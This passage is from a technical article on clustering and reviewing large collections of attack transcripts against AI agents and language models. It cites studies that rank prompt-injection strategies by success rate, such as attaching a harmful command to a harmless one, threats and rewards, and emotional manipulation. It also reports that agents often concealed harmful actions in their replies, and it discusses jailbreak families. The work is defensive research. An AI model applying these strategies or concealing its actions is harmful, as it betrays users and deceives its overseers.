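Dziemian and colleagues used a process much like Clio's to produce the list of 27 attack strategies that they ranked by success rate. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first tagged each submission in their competition with up to eight specific strategies and described each strategy, producing more than 150,000 descriptions. The team then embedded the descriptions rather than the attacks and used k-means to group them into nearly 1,000 clusters.

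Gemini 3 Flash then named each cluster from ten randomly chosen descriptions. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, cut the nearly 1,000 names down to a short list, which the researchers inspected by hand before settling on 27 strategies. They assigned these strategies to all the attempts, an average of four to each.

Allowing several strategies per attack is the best feature of this design. K-means puts each description in one cluster, but a mixed attack with four descriptions can appear in four clusters rather than only one.

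The riskiest step is the reduction from nearly 1,000 names to 27. Each final strategy replaces an average of about 37 names, and a model made most of those decisions before anyone looked at the list. An unusual strategy could have been lost at this step, and the manual inspection would not have recovered it, because inspecting a short list can reveal overlaps and bad names but not omissions. A sensible safeguard is to record which final strategy absorbed each original name and to have someone read the names that fitted worst.

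The sample of ten is also small. A cluster holds about 150 descriptions on average, so the naming model received about 7% of them. If a tenth of a cluster described a different strategy, there was about a one-in-three chance that the sample included no example of it.

The first round of tagging produced a little over two strategies per submission, while tagging with the final list produced four per attempt. The two averages cover different sets of messages, but the increase may also mean that the final definitions are broad, or that a model finds more strategies when it has a list to choose from. Wrong assignments would also distort the strategies' success rates and could change the order of the top two, which are nearly tied.

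The list is more informative about large differences. Dziemian and colleagues compared the three most successful strategies against each kind of agent (tool-calling, coding and computer-use). Only one strategy, attaching a harmful command to a harmless one, appeared in more than one top three. A defence tuned to one kind of agent may therefore miss the attacks that work best on another.

### How labels go wrong

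A label that fits every sampled transcript can still mislead reviewers, because it may describe only the sample, as the table above suggests, or it may be too general.

In *COMPREHEND*, Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues (2026) explain why general labels are so common. Most systems form the clusters first and name them afterwards. If a cluster contains very different texts, only a vague label can describe them all accurately, and changing the naming prompt can't fix that. The problem gets worse at higher levels of a hierarchy, where each label has to cover more.

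A label can also make a cluster seem coherent when it isn't. K-means always returns the requested number of clusters, and a language model told to name one will nearly always produce a name. The word "and" in a label often indicates that the cluster mixes unrelated subjects. For example, Clio's category of complex topics and technology problems is accurately named, but its two subjects have little to do with each other.

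A team can measure this tendency by mixing in a few fake clusters of randomly chosen transcripts. If the model names the fake clusters as confidently as the real ones, its confidence is no evidence that the transcripts in a cluster share a theme. The prompt should also let the model answer that there is no common theme.

### Testing labels on unseen texts

A good way to test cluster labels is to have a model sort texts using only the labels, with texts that weren't used to write them. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) did this in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* to check the subject labels on their training data. They sorted web texts into 64 clusters. For each cluster, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet texts from near the centre and texts from neighbouring clusters, and it wrote a title, a description and rules for what belongs and what doesn't. They then gave the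 model all 64 labels and one unseen text at a time, and asked it to choose a single cluster. It chose correctly 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing.

The labels therefore contain a lot of information about the clusters, but someone who relied on them would look in the wrong cluster for nearly half of the texts. Poor labels don't explain all of these errors, because the clusters may overlap, a text may lie on a boundary, or the model may misread it. A table of which clusters the model confuses helps to separate these causes. If the model keeps confusing the same two clusters, they may need clearer labels or may be one group.

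Random guessing is also too easy a standard for attack data, where clusters differ greatly in size. If the largest cluster holds 24% of the transcripts, a model that always chose it would be right 24% of the time. Overall accuracy should be well above that, and the team should also calculate accuracy separately for each cluster so that good results on large clusters don't hide failures on small ones.

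### Checking coherence

Islam (2026), in *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs*, uses a language model to reject bad clusters. The data were social media posts about veganism, 20,000 from X and 1,752 from Bluesky. HDBSCAN formed the clusters. GPT-4o summarised each one from the five posts closest to its centre, then judged whether those posts supported the summary. The method discarded clusters that failed this check and merged clusters with very similar summaries. On X, this reduced 359 clusters to 232.

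The model's check on each summary is weak because it uses the same five posts the model summarised. It can catch a cluster whose central posts have little in common, but it would pass a summary that fits only those five posts. Checking the summary against five posts from the edge of the cluster would be a much harder test and take the same amount of compute.

In a stricter evaluation, GPT-4o assigned a final label to every post, and two experts judged 500 of these assignments from each platform. They accepted 78% of the labels on X and 90% on Bluesky. This is good evidence that the labels were usable, but it reveals little about the original clusters, because GPT-4o based each label on the post's text.

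### Checking entailment

Balakrishnan and colleagues score a cluster's label on entailment, which is the share of the label's content that a randomly chosen member of the cluster supports. A vague label could score well on entailment, so they also measure informativeness and specificity. Informativeness is the share of a member's important content that the label retains. Specificity is the label's entailment score for members minus its score for a very similar text from outside the cluster.

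For example, the label "Tries to make the model break its rules" fits every attack in a cluster, so its entailment score is 100%, but it also fits every attack outside the cluster, so its specificity is 0.

The researchers compared two ways of organising 256 user requests. EvalTree, an existing system, splits the requests repeatedly with k-means and gives each group a short name. COMPREHEND works from the bottom up. It pairs each request with a similar one, has a language model describe only what they have in common, and then pairs these descriptions in the same way until one remains. Because grouping and naming alternate, the model never describes more than two texts at once.

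| Measure | EvalTree | EvalTree, longer labels | COMPREHEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per label | 5.7 | 19.4 | 21.6 |
| Entailment | 36.3% | 29.9% | 55.9% |
| Informativeness | 22.9% | 41.7% | 49.1% |
| Specificity, in points | 13.0 | 17.3 | 32.5 |

The middle column shows that telling a model to write more is not enough, because the longer labels retained more of each request's content but also included more that wasn't true of the members. COMPREHEND improved on all three measures, partly because its prompts allow only what both texts share. That instruction is easy to add to any naming prompt.

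Even so, a cluster member supported, on average, only 56% of COMPREHEND's label for the cluster. This average covers every level of the hierarchy, including very broad groups near the top, so labels for small clusters should fit their members better.

A language model scored the labels, and people checked its scoring on 30 of them. The human raters gave an average entailment score of 66% for the two requests that each label summarised and 59% for a similar request from outside. The gap was only seven points, so even these careful labels often fitted a neighbouring text almost as well. The model's averages were close to the human ones, but the human raters barely agreed with one another on entailment, with a correlation of 0.12. The measure is therefore better for comparing two naming methods over many clusters than for deciding whether a single label is good.

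None of these three tests used attack transcripts. An attack label has to describe how a message manipulates a model, which may be harder to judge than what the message is about. A team should therefore expect lower scores and run the tests on its own data.

### Having a model read every transcript

Language models can form groups as well as name them. In TopicGPT (Pham et al., 2023), a model reads a sample of texts and proposes topics, adding a new one only when no existing topic fits. The model then merges similar topics and assigns every text to a topic, with a supporting quotation. LLooM (Lam et al., 2024) has a model extract short points from the texts, clusters the points and turns each cluster into a concept with a written test for membership. The model then applies each test to every text. Both systems group texts by written definitions, whereas k-means groups them by distance from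 a cluster's centre.

Islam compared several of these methods by having people judge whether the assigned theme matched the post.

| Method | Accepted on X | Accepted on Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | 30.4% | 36.2% |
| BERTopic | 38.7% | 42.4% |
| TopicGPT | 72.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o with Islam's labels | 78.4% | 89.8% |

The comparison puts LDA at a disadvantage because it had only ten topics for X and five for Bluesky. But the gap between the two older methods and those in which a model reads every post is too large to be explained by this alone.

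The research organisation Transluce develops Docent, a widely known tool for analysing transcripts of AI agents, and has also moved towards reading them. In Docent's older workflow, a user described a behaviour, a language model searched the transcripts for it, and the software clustered the results. Transluce states in the documentation that it no longer recommends this as a primary workflow, but gives no reason.

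Transluce instead recommends having a model answer a question about each transcript separately, then using a single further call to group all the answers. For example, a user might first ask whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, then have the model group the failures by cause. The group names it proposes can then become the only permitted answers when a model reads the transcripts again, which makes the grouping consistent.

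The change is limited, because language models already read the transcripts in the old workflow. In the new workflow, they also group the transcripts in a separate reading step with its own prompt. This is useful for attack data because a user can tell the model to group attacks by technique and ignore the topic, whereas embeddings often group them by topic even when the user wants to group by technique.

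The main limit is how much text the model can take in one call. At 100 tokens per answer, a model that accepts a million tokens can group about 10,000 transcripts at once. The answers for all 271,588 attempts in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran would take about 27 million tokens, so the model would have to work in batches and then reconcile the categories from each batch.

### The case for embeddings

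Dar argues that having a language model read every agent run is impractical at production scale because of the cost, the delay and providers' usage limits. Computing embeddings is much cheaper and happens only once. If the user later changes the categories, the software can reassign every step from the stored embeddings, whereas a language model would have to read everything again. Dar makes this argument as the developer of an embedding-based product and rates the costs only as low, medium or high.

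A rough calculation suggests that the argument is right for long agent runs and wrong for short attacks. At Clio's assumed 1,000 tokens per conversation, summarising all 271,588 tries would cost about $120 with the small model Clio assumes, or about $1,500 with the larger model it uses for naming. Either is far cheaper than paying a person for the 9,000 hours the work would take. But reading one agent run of 2.5 million tokens with the larger model would cost $7.50, so reading 10,000 of them would cost $75,000 for each new question. Docent reduces the cost of revisions by storing the results of unchanged steps, but answering a new question about the full transcripts still requires reading them again.

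Clusters that take little compute to produce can also be good enough to find problems. Dar lists five problems that users found with Taxi, mostly from a single pass of k-means. In one case, users traced a cluster of almost identical login failures across many runs to a single expired credential. In another, they found from a cluster that agents were investigating things outside their permitted scope. These are selected successes, and nobody knows how many problems the clusters missed. They do show that embeddings are suited to finding problems that repeat in nearly the same words.

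Dar's own experiment used 87,140 steps that four AI models had taken while reviewing the same 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in code. Clusters based on embeddings separated the steps by what the code was about, such as database queries or web forms, rather than by what the agents were doing. Dar used text patterns to separate them by action, which worked because agents phrase their actions in regular ways, but attackers vary their wording far more. Patterns also can't handle denials, so one that looks for a claim that some input is safe will also match a sentence saying that it isn't.

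For most collections of attack messages, the two approaches work best together. A small model can describe the technique in every transcript, k-means can group the descriptions, and a stronger model can name the groups. A model then assigns each description one or more of those names. Taxi's experimental version of this last step includes the answer "none of these", which is worth keeping in any copy of the design because the model would otherwise have to give every unfamiliar attack the name of a familiar one.

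## Keeping rare but important attacks

An attack that fits none of the existing names may be the most valuable one in the collection and the easiest to lose. Duplicate removal can hide it by choosing a milder near-duplicate to represent the group. Suppose 40 messages share one long template. In 39 of them, the payload is an instruction to an agent to list a customer's orders, and in the last it is an instruction to delete the customer's account. The messages differ by only a few words, so all 40 can count as near-duplicates even under a strict similarity threshold. If a program picks the representative at random, reviewers have a 1 in 40 chance of seeing the deletion request.

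Density-based clustering can label a rare attack as noise because it has too few close neighbours. Reviewers who check only the named clusters will then miss it, as they would miss the 2,557 successful attacks among Harandizadeh and colleagues' outliers.

K-means assigns every transcript to a cluster, but a rare attack can end up in a large cluster whose label doesn't mention it. If 12 of a cluster's 2,000 transcripts use a new technique, a random sample of 50 used to name the cluster will contain none of them about three times in four.

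### Rarity and importance

An attack's rarity is a poor guide to its importance. The clearest evidence is the transfer test by Dziemian and colleagues, in which the 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 transferred best. They made up 1.6% of the 2,679 attacks in the test, which included at most nine attacks for each model-scenario pair.

| Attacks that had worked on | Number in the benchmark | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
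|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | – | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the weaker models |

A filter that dropped the smallest of these groups would have dropped the attacks that threaten the most models. The limit of nine per pair helped preserve them. About 60 of the competition's 8,648 successes were against Opus, so a purely random sample of 2,679 would have contained about 19 of them instead of 44.

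However, these attacks were rare because few attempts on Opus succeeded. Their wording wasn't necessarily unusual, and some may have been variants of popular templates. The result shows that a small group of attacks can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that oddly worded attacks usually matter.

A rare strategy can also succeed more often than a common one. Promises of reward and threats of punishment appeared in only about 6,600 attempts but had the third-highest success rate of the competition's 27 strategies, at 4.0%. The most common strategy, giving a plausible reason for the harmful action, succeeded in 3.5% of about 138,500 attempts. Emotional manipulation was the rarest of the three, with about 1,150 attempts, and succeeded in 1.6% of them.

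### Twelve attacks in a pile of 3,000

Suppose that an attacker finds a new technique and uses it in 12 variants. The team runs HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 15, so the variants can't form a cluster and land among 3,000 transcripts labelled as noise. If reviewers read n of the N noise transcripts at random, the chance that they read at least one of m variants is

1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵐ

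where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. For a sample of 200, this gives 1 − (1 − 200/3,000)¹² = 0.56. Smaller families are much harder to find:

| Variants in the noise | Chance that a sample of 200 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56% | 660 |
| 6 | 34% | 1,180 |
| 3 | 19% | 1,900 |
| 1 | 7% | 2,850 |

At two minutes each, 660 transcripts take 22 hours to read, and the entire pile takes 100.

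A reviewer may also read a variant without recognising it. A sample of 200 has only a 19% chance of including two or more of the 12, so a reviewer who finds one will probably see a single odd message, with no sign that 11 others exist. Searching the stored embeddings for that message's nearest neighbours would find the others in seconds. Reviewers should run that search on anything in the noise that looks interesting.

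### Choosing what reviewers see

The simplest remedy for overly aggressive duplicate removal is to fold duplicates instead of deleting them. A folded transcript stays in the database, attached to its representative, and reviewers can still open it. At 10 kilobytes each, all 271,588 attempts in the competition would take less than 3 gigabytes of storage.

Folding also keeps a count of the copies, which can help find a family in the noise. If the 12 variants are similar enough to fold together, their representative is a noise item with 11 copies, and sorting the noise by number of copies will put it near the top.

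Most reviewers will still read only the representatives. For a security review, the best representative is usually the most harmful member of the group or, if several are equally harmful, the one that worked on the most resistant model. Choosing it this way requires a severity score for every transcript. A small language model can score short attacks at about the cost of summarising them.

The most severe member of a group is not typical of it, so success rates must come from the full groups. If one of a group's 40 attempts succeeded and that attempt represents the group, counting only representatives gives a success rate of 100% instead of 2.5%.

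A single success is also weak evidence that an attack works. Suppose 40 variants each have a 5% chance of succeeding. About two will succeed, and whichever becomes the representative will still fail 95% of the time when rerun. Five reruns expose most such flukes. An attack with a 5% success rate has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in at least three of five reruns, while one with a 50% success rate has a 50% chance.

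The record of which models an attack works on is also incomplete. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their benchmark on Opus, about 67 attacks succeeded. At most 44 of these were original Opus attacks, so more than 20 had previously been recorded as working only on other models.

Splitting the transcripts by outcome before removing duplicates ensures that a success is never discarded as a duplicate of a failure. If 150 of 1,000 groups contain both outcomes, reviewers get 1,150 representatives instead of 1,000, which is a small increase.

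The recorded outcome should be more detailed than a yes or no. Most scenarios in the competition checked both whether the agent took the harmful action and whether its visible reply concealed what had happened. When Opus took the harmful action, its reply passed the second check only 24% of the time. With a single success flag, the remaining cases would count as failures and could be grouped with refusals, even though the agent had taken the harmful action.

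### Quotas and a second clustering

A review quota reserves a fixed number of readings for each cluster, however small, and for the noise. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, used an early version to choose which of a model's outputs people should label. They embedded the outputs, clustered them with k-means and sampled equally from each cluster. Exploring the outputs this way led them to add a "neither" label to "true" and "false", for opinions and for claims too vague or obscure to judge.

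A reviewer who reads five random transcripts from each cluster is 100 times as likely to read a given transcript from a cluster of 40 as one from a cluster of 4,000. The sample does not reflect the collection, so any overall rate has to weight each cluster by its size. Equal quotas also usually miss rare attacks in large clusters. If 12 members of a cluster of 2,000 are unusual, five random readings have a 3% chance of including one of them. Large clusters need more readings, including some of the members farthest from the centre.

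The quota for the noise should start with the successful attacks. At the competition's overall success rate of 3.2%, a pile of 3,000 contains about 96 successes, which one person can read in just over three hours. If the new technique works 30% of the time, there is a 99% chance that at least one of its 12 variants is among those successes. If it works no better than average, the chance is only 32%, but missing it also matters less.

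Clustering the noise again at a finer scale suits small attack families. The team could run HDBSCAN on the noise alone with a minimum cluster size of 5, but would also need to lower minimum samples to below 12. The main clusters stay intact because this second run excludes them.

Suppose the second run finds 60 small clusters and the 12 variants form one of them. Reading two transcripts from each cluster takes 120 readings and is certain to include two of the variants. If the budget is 200 readings, the other 80 can go to a random sample of the rest. But a lower minimum cluster size also produces more accidental clusters, because five unrelated messages can lie close together by chance. A second clustering also can't help with an attack that occurs only once.

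### Outlier scores

For one-off attacks, a team can rank the noise by how isolated each transcript is. The simplest score is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Markus Breunig and colleagues published in 2000, instead compares an item's density with that of its neighbours. It can therefore pick out an odd item just outside a tight cluster, even if the distance is small by the standards of the whole collection. The calculation has three steps:

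reach(a, b) = max( distance from b to its k-th neighbour, d(a, b) )

density(a) = 1 / (average of reach(a, b) over the k nearest neighbours b of a)

LOF(a) = (average density of a's neighbours) / density(a)

A score near 1 means that an item's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours'. The clustering example had seven points (0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30). With k = 2, the average reach from 30 to its neighbours 12 and 11 is 18.5, so its density is 0.054. Those neighbours have densities of 0.667 and 0.5, which average 0.583. The LOF of 30 is therefore 0.583 / 0.054 = 10.8, while the other six points score between 0.9 and 1.3.

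GLOSH is a similar score that reuses HDBSCAN's calculations, and hdbscan's *Outlier Detection* explains how to get it from the same library. Ghosh, Naldi and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Parameter-free Outlier Detection using HDBSCAN* Outlier Profiles*, give a formula that simplifies to

GLOSH(x) = 1 − (smallest core distance in x's closest cluster) / (core distance of x)

The closest cluster is the one that x joins first as the allowed distance grows. The point 30 has a core distance of 19 and joins a cluster whose densest points have a core distance of 1, so its score is 1 − 1/19 = 0.95. The point 0 scores 0.5, and the point 1 scores 0.

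Both scores can miss small families because the members count as one another's neighbours. Suppose the 12 variants are 0.2 apart, and the nearest other transcripts are 0.9 away, in a large cluster whose members are 0.3 apart. With k = 10, all of a variant's neighbours are other variants, and its LOF is exactly 1. With k = 20, nine of the neighbours come from the large cluster, and the LOF rises to 1.9. The widely used Python library scikit-learn sets k to 20 by default in *LocalOutlierFactor*. An example in its documentation recommends a k above the minimum cluster size, which here means above 15.

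Ghosh and colleagues observed the same effect when they added artificial groups of similar outliers to a collection of newsgroup posts. They measured precision as the share of true outliers among the n highest scores, where n was the number of outliers. GLOSH had a precision of 0 at neighbourhood settings of 5, 10 and 25, and 1 at 50. LOF had a precision of at most 0.06 at settings up to 50, and reached 1 at 100. The plain distance to the k-th neighbour was less sensitive to the setting, with a precision of 0.39 to 0.74 at settings up to 50. A team looking for small families should therefore try several settings.

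Real outliers are much harder to find than artificial ones. When the outliers were posts from a real category, the best precision on the newsgroup data was 0.13 for GLOSH and 0.20 for LOF. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) reports similarly poor results with posts offering things for sale, which made up 12% of its newsgroup test set. For each of 33 embeddings, it averages the area under the precision-recall curve (roughly the average precision down the ranking) across ten detection methods. These averages ranged from 11% to 23%, while a random ranking would score about 12%.

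These scores measure how isolated a text is, and a text can be isolated for many harmless reasons. Xiao and Fan point out that a text can be anomalous because of a rare topic, an unusual style or irregular grammar. In a collection of attacks, the top of the ranking will probably be full of gibberish, messages in rare languages and formatting errors such as truncated logs. Scoring each language separately and setting broken records aside will clear many of these from the top. Deleting them from the collection would be a mistake, because some automated attacks contain strings that look like nonsense.

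Even an imprecise ranking can be useful. If half of the important one-off attacks are among the 200 highest-scoring transcripts out of 3,000, reading those 200 finds 7.5 times as many as reading 200 at random would. But variants of one attack get similar scores, so a bad ranking can place all of them too low to be read. Some of the transcripts should therefore still be chosen at random.

### Distance from known attacks

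A team with a library of known attacks can rank transcripts by how far they are from anything in it:

novelty(x) = 1 − (highest cosine similarity between x and any attack in the library)

The 12 variants' similarity to one another doesn't affect this score, as long as none of them is in the library. Comparing 3,000 noise transcripts with 5,000 known attacks takes 15 million calculations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Reviewers can add everything they have read to the library, including the gibberish, so the same junk doesn't return to the top of the list.

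Some of Xiao and Fan's experiments closely resemble this use. In five of them, detectors were trained on one category of encyclopaedia entries and tested on picking out entries from four others. When scored by distance to the third-nearest training entry, an entry from another category scored higher than one from the training category 84% to 95% of the time, averaged over the embeddings. In two collections of film reviews, where the detectors were trained only on positive reviews and tested on picking out negative ones, the figures were 57% and 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

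A new harm topic will therefore probably stand out, but a new technique applied to a familiar topic may not. Comparing descriptions of the technique instead of the raw messages should help. A language model could also judge novelty directly. On smaller samples of the same film reviews, Mistral-7B, given 100 positive reviews for reference, scored 73% and 82%, while the embedding methods scored between 48% and 56%. It did much worse than embeddings on most other tests, but it is a small, old model, and current ones would probably do better.

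### Attacks that are rare because they are new

Some attacks are rare only because few people have discovered them yet. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied how jailbreaks changed between February and December 2023, using a dated set of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

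Retraining the detector every week on its own predictions largely solved this problem. Over the whole period, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while flagging 0.1% of ordinary requests, compared with 95.8% of jailbreaks for the detector that stayed fixed. But this retraining works only when attacks change gradually. Among attacks that had produced harmful replies, the retrained detector caught only 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG, two families of automatically generated attacks that were absent from the training data.

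About 3,000 of the jailbreaks in the dataset come from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the best ones. The researchers used the votes to simulate daily use and had each template first appear on the day its votes peaked, which removes the period when it was still rare. The results therefore show how a detector performs as popular attacks replace one another, but not how early it could catch a new one.

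A fixed set of k-means clusters also becomes outdated, because a transcript with a new technique is assigned to the nearest old cluster. An easy remedy is to use timestamps to select recent transcripts for reading. Suppose the 3,000 noise transcripts arrived evenly over 30 days, and all 12 variants came in the last two. About 200 of the noise transcripts came from those two days, so reading them finds every variant, whereas a random sample of the same size has a 56% chance of finding at least one. This works only for attacks that arrive in a burst, so it can supplement random sampling but not replace it.

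Piet and colleagues also tested a method that identifies jailbreaks by their effects instead of their wording. It considers only messages that produced a harmful reply. A language model separates each message's template from its payload (the harmful request), which it did correctly 95% of the time. The method then inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, each for a different type of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a model. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the method flags the template as a jailbreak.

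This method caught 51% of the harmful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the harmful GCG attacks, about five times as many as the retrained detector. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary requests. Some of the false alarms were harmful requests that the test model answered without a jailbreak, and others were harmless messages containing words such as "wound" that set off the harm filter.

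The ten test runs per message would take a lot of compute for a whole collection but are manageable for the noise. The 96 or so successes in a pile of 3,000 would need about 960 runs. The method misses attacks written for one request, because their templates don't work with other payloads. Piet and colleagues tested it only on single-message jailbreaks. For indirect injections, a team would have to replace the harmful questions with harmful actions and check the agent's tool calls as well as its replies.

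## Testing whether clusters mean anything to reviewers

Reviewers use clusters to decide what to read and what to skip, so a team should test the clusters before relying on them. Some tests take minutes and need only the embeddings and the cluster numbers.

### Separation and density

Teams often try several numbers of clusters and keep the one with the highest average silhouette, a score that compares an item's average distance to the rest of its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. This score favours compact, round clusters. Suppose an attacker revises one message ten times, and the eleven versions lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, ..., 10. An unrelated family lies at 14, 15 and 16. The last version is on average 5.5 away from the other versions but only 5 away from the unrelated family, so its silhouette is (5 − 5.5) / 5.5 = −0.09. A negative score suggests that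 the message is in the wrong cluster, even though its closest relative is 1 away and the unrelated family is at least 4 away.

DBCV, which Davoud Moulavi and colleagues published in 2014, suits such chains better. For each cluster, it compares the longest link needed to hold the cluster together with the gap to the nearest other cluster:

validity = (gap − longest link) / max(gap, longest link)

With plain distances, both families score (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75. DBCV itself adjusts the distances for density, much as HDBSCAN does, and weights each cluster by its share of all items. *An efficient density-based clustering algorithm using reverse nearest neighbour* (2018) reports that DBCV outperformed the silhouette for density-based algorithms. But *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025) found that DBCV was only about as good as the best traditional scores on round clusters,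 and that most other density-based scores did worse. The same benchmark describes the silhouette as robust across varied problems, so it makes sense to compute both DBCV and the silhouette.

The two scores also treat noise differently. The silhouette does not account for noise, so analysts usually leave noise items out. DBCV effectively gives each one a score of 0, according to *Internal Evaluation of Density-Based Clusterings with Noise* (2025). The HDBSCAN run that labelled 81% of the prompt-injection templates as noise could therefore score at most 0.19, even if all of those templates really were isolated. The same paper found that the DBCV score can change when the same data arrive in a different order. *Fast and Memory-Light Evaluation of Density-Based Clusterings with the DISCO Index* (2026) describes a newer index that checks whether each noise item lies in a sparse region far from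 all clusters, which is useful when a team plans to read the noise separately.

### Stability

Clusters are not worth naming if they change when nothing important has changed. The easiest test is to repeat the clustering with another random seed and compare the two results with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). Large clusters dominate the ARI because it compares pairs of transcripts, and a cluster of 4,000 forms about 8 million pairs while a cluster of 40 forms only 780. A team should therefore also match each cluster with its closest counterpart in the second run. If a cluster of 40 shares 30 transcripts with a counterpart of 38, their Jaccard similarity is 30 / 48, or 0.63, and a quarter of the original members are missing from the counterpart.

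Resampling is a harder test. The team draws two random samples of 80%, clusters each separately, and compares the results on the transcripts the samples share, about 64% of the collection. A small family of 12 keeps fewer than ten members on average, so HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 10 will often lose it only because the sample is smaller. Leaving out all of one attacker's transcripts is more informative than leaving out random ones, because a cluster that disappears when that attacker's transcripts are removed probably consists of that person's template.

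Changing the encoder is the strictest of these tests. If two encoders give similar clusters, the grouping doesn't depend on the quirks of one of them. If the clusters differ, at least one set reflects something other than what reviewers care about, but the comparison doesn't show which.

### Good scores for the wrong reason

Clusters can be well separated and perfectly stable because they reflect how someone assembled the collection. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) ran k-means on several mixed collections and chose the number of clusters with the best silhouette score. On Swiss court summaries in German, French and Italian, the clusters essentially matched the three languages.

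Their results on summaries of US Supreme Court cases are more worrying. When the summaries came from two sources, the silhouette favoured two clusters with both encoders, but the clusters matched the sources with an ARI of 0.85 for one encoder and near zero for the other. With three sources, the ARIs were 0.74 and 0.08. Choosing the best silhouette therefore gave the same number of clusters with both encoders, but the clusters had entirely different meanings.

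Attack transcripts offer many such shortcuts, including task descriptions, log formats, languages and the habits of prolific attackers. The team can check for them by comparing the clusters with every metadata field it has kept. For fields with a few values, such as dataset, scenario or target model, a table of counts is enough, and adjusted mutual information (AMI) summarises the table in one number. For message length, the team can sort the transcripts into ten equally large groups from shortest to longest. A cluster is suspect if 70% of its members fall in one length group.

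Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, published a table that allows this check on red-team data. They combined 14,791 dialogues from three red-teaming exercises and a set of conversations that users had flagged. One exercise was their own, in which attackers received specific instructions, and the others came from Anthropic and the hacker conference DEF CON. They embedded whole dialogues, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP and formed 20 clusters with Ward's method. Five of the clusters illustrate the range:

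| Cluster label | Dialogues | Largest source | Share from that source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punting, unable to respond | 170 | Flagged by users | 99% |
| Help requests for malicious acts | 884 | Anthropic | 90% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 1,263 | STAR | 80% |
| Crime, malicious use | 1,021 | Anthropic | 55% |
| Politically sensitive | 689 | STAR | 38% |

Someone who knew only a dialogue's cluster could guess its source correctly 66% of the time, compared with 27% if they always guessed the largest source.

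A cluster can come mostly from one source and still be correct. STAR instructed its attackers to target demographic groups, so a cluster about bias should contain mostly their dialogues. The two clusters about crime and malicious acts are harder to explain. Their labels are nearly the same, but one is almost entirely from Anthropic and the other is mixed, so the division between them may come partly from the style or format of one exercise. Clustering the Anthropic dialogues alone would help settle this, because if the same division appears there, it isn't just a difference between sources.

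A similar experiment can identify clusters that depend on boilerplate. The team deletes the passages that most members of a cluster share, then embeds the remaining text again. If the members scatter, the cluster depended on those passages. It is an artefact and should be discarded if the organisers wrote them, but if the attackers did, it is a template family, which may be what the reviewers want.

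### Removing the source from the embeddings

A team that knows each transcript's source can also remove the source's influence before clustering. Fan, Sachan and colleagues did this in *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) with LEACE, which removes every linear trace of a chosen label while changing the embeddings as little as possible. Afterwards, all sources have the same average embedding.

They tested it on newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders that people had sorted into 21 topics. K-means clusters matched the topics better after the removal with all ten encoders. With GIST-small, a small open encoder, the ARI on all three sources together doubled from 0.13 to 0.26, which is still only modest agreement.

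Like subtracting each source's average embedding, LEACE can remove a technique that is typical of one source. It also needs enough texts per label. Removing the source didn't help Fan and colleagues with news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles, and a competition with hundreds of attackers has the same structure. LEACE also leaves nonlinear traces. On the Swiss court summaries, Kiepura and colleagues found that a linear classifier could barely recover the language after the removal (0.58, where 0.5 is guessing), but a small neural network still scored 0.92. The metadata check is therefore worth repeating on the new clusters.

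### Finding the intruder

None of these tests can establish that a cluster makes sense to a person. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the classic test for that, using topic models, which describe each topic by its most probable words. In its word intrusion task, people saw five of those words and one word from another topic, in random order, and had to pick the one that didn't belong. A random guess is right one time in six. In a second task, people read a document's title and opening, then had to pick the intruder from four topics, the other three being the model's top topics for that document. A random guess there is right one time in four.

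Eight people did each task, on topics from about 8,400 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Their mistakes could also reveal flaws in a topic. In one topic of political words, seven of the eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, correctly spotting that it didn't fit even though the model had put it there.

The researchers compared the results with held-out likelihood, the standard automatic score at the time, which measures how well a model predicts the words of unseen documents. The correlated topic model usually had the best likelihood but did worst with human judges. Across the models, human results on word intrusion tended to get worse as likelihood improved, so choosing the model with the best automatic score would often have meant choosing topics that made less sense.

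The test is easy to adapt to attack transcripts. A reviewer sees five transcripts from one cluster and one from another, or short descriptions if the transcripts are long, and tries to pick the odd one out. If eight reviewers were guessing, four or more would be correct only 3% of the time. At that rate, about one in 40 meaningless clusters would still pass, so a pass on its own is weak evidence that any particular cluster is meaningful.

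The choice of intruder matters more than the number of reviewers. If the clusters are supposed to represent techniques, reviewers can spot a weapons attack among five fraud attacks without thinking about technique. The intruder should share the others' harm topic, source and approximate length, and preferably come from a neighbouring cluster. The five cluster members should come from different attackers and templates, so that reviewers can't find the intruder just by matching sentences.

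### Inferring a category and applying it

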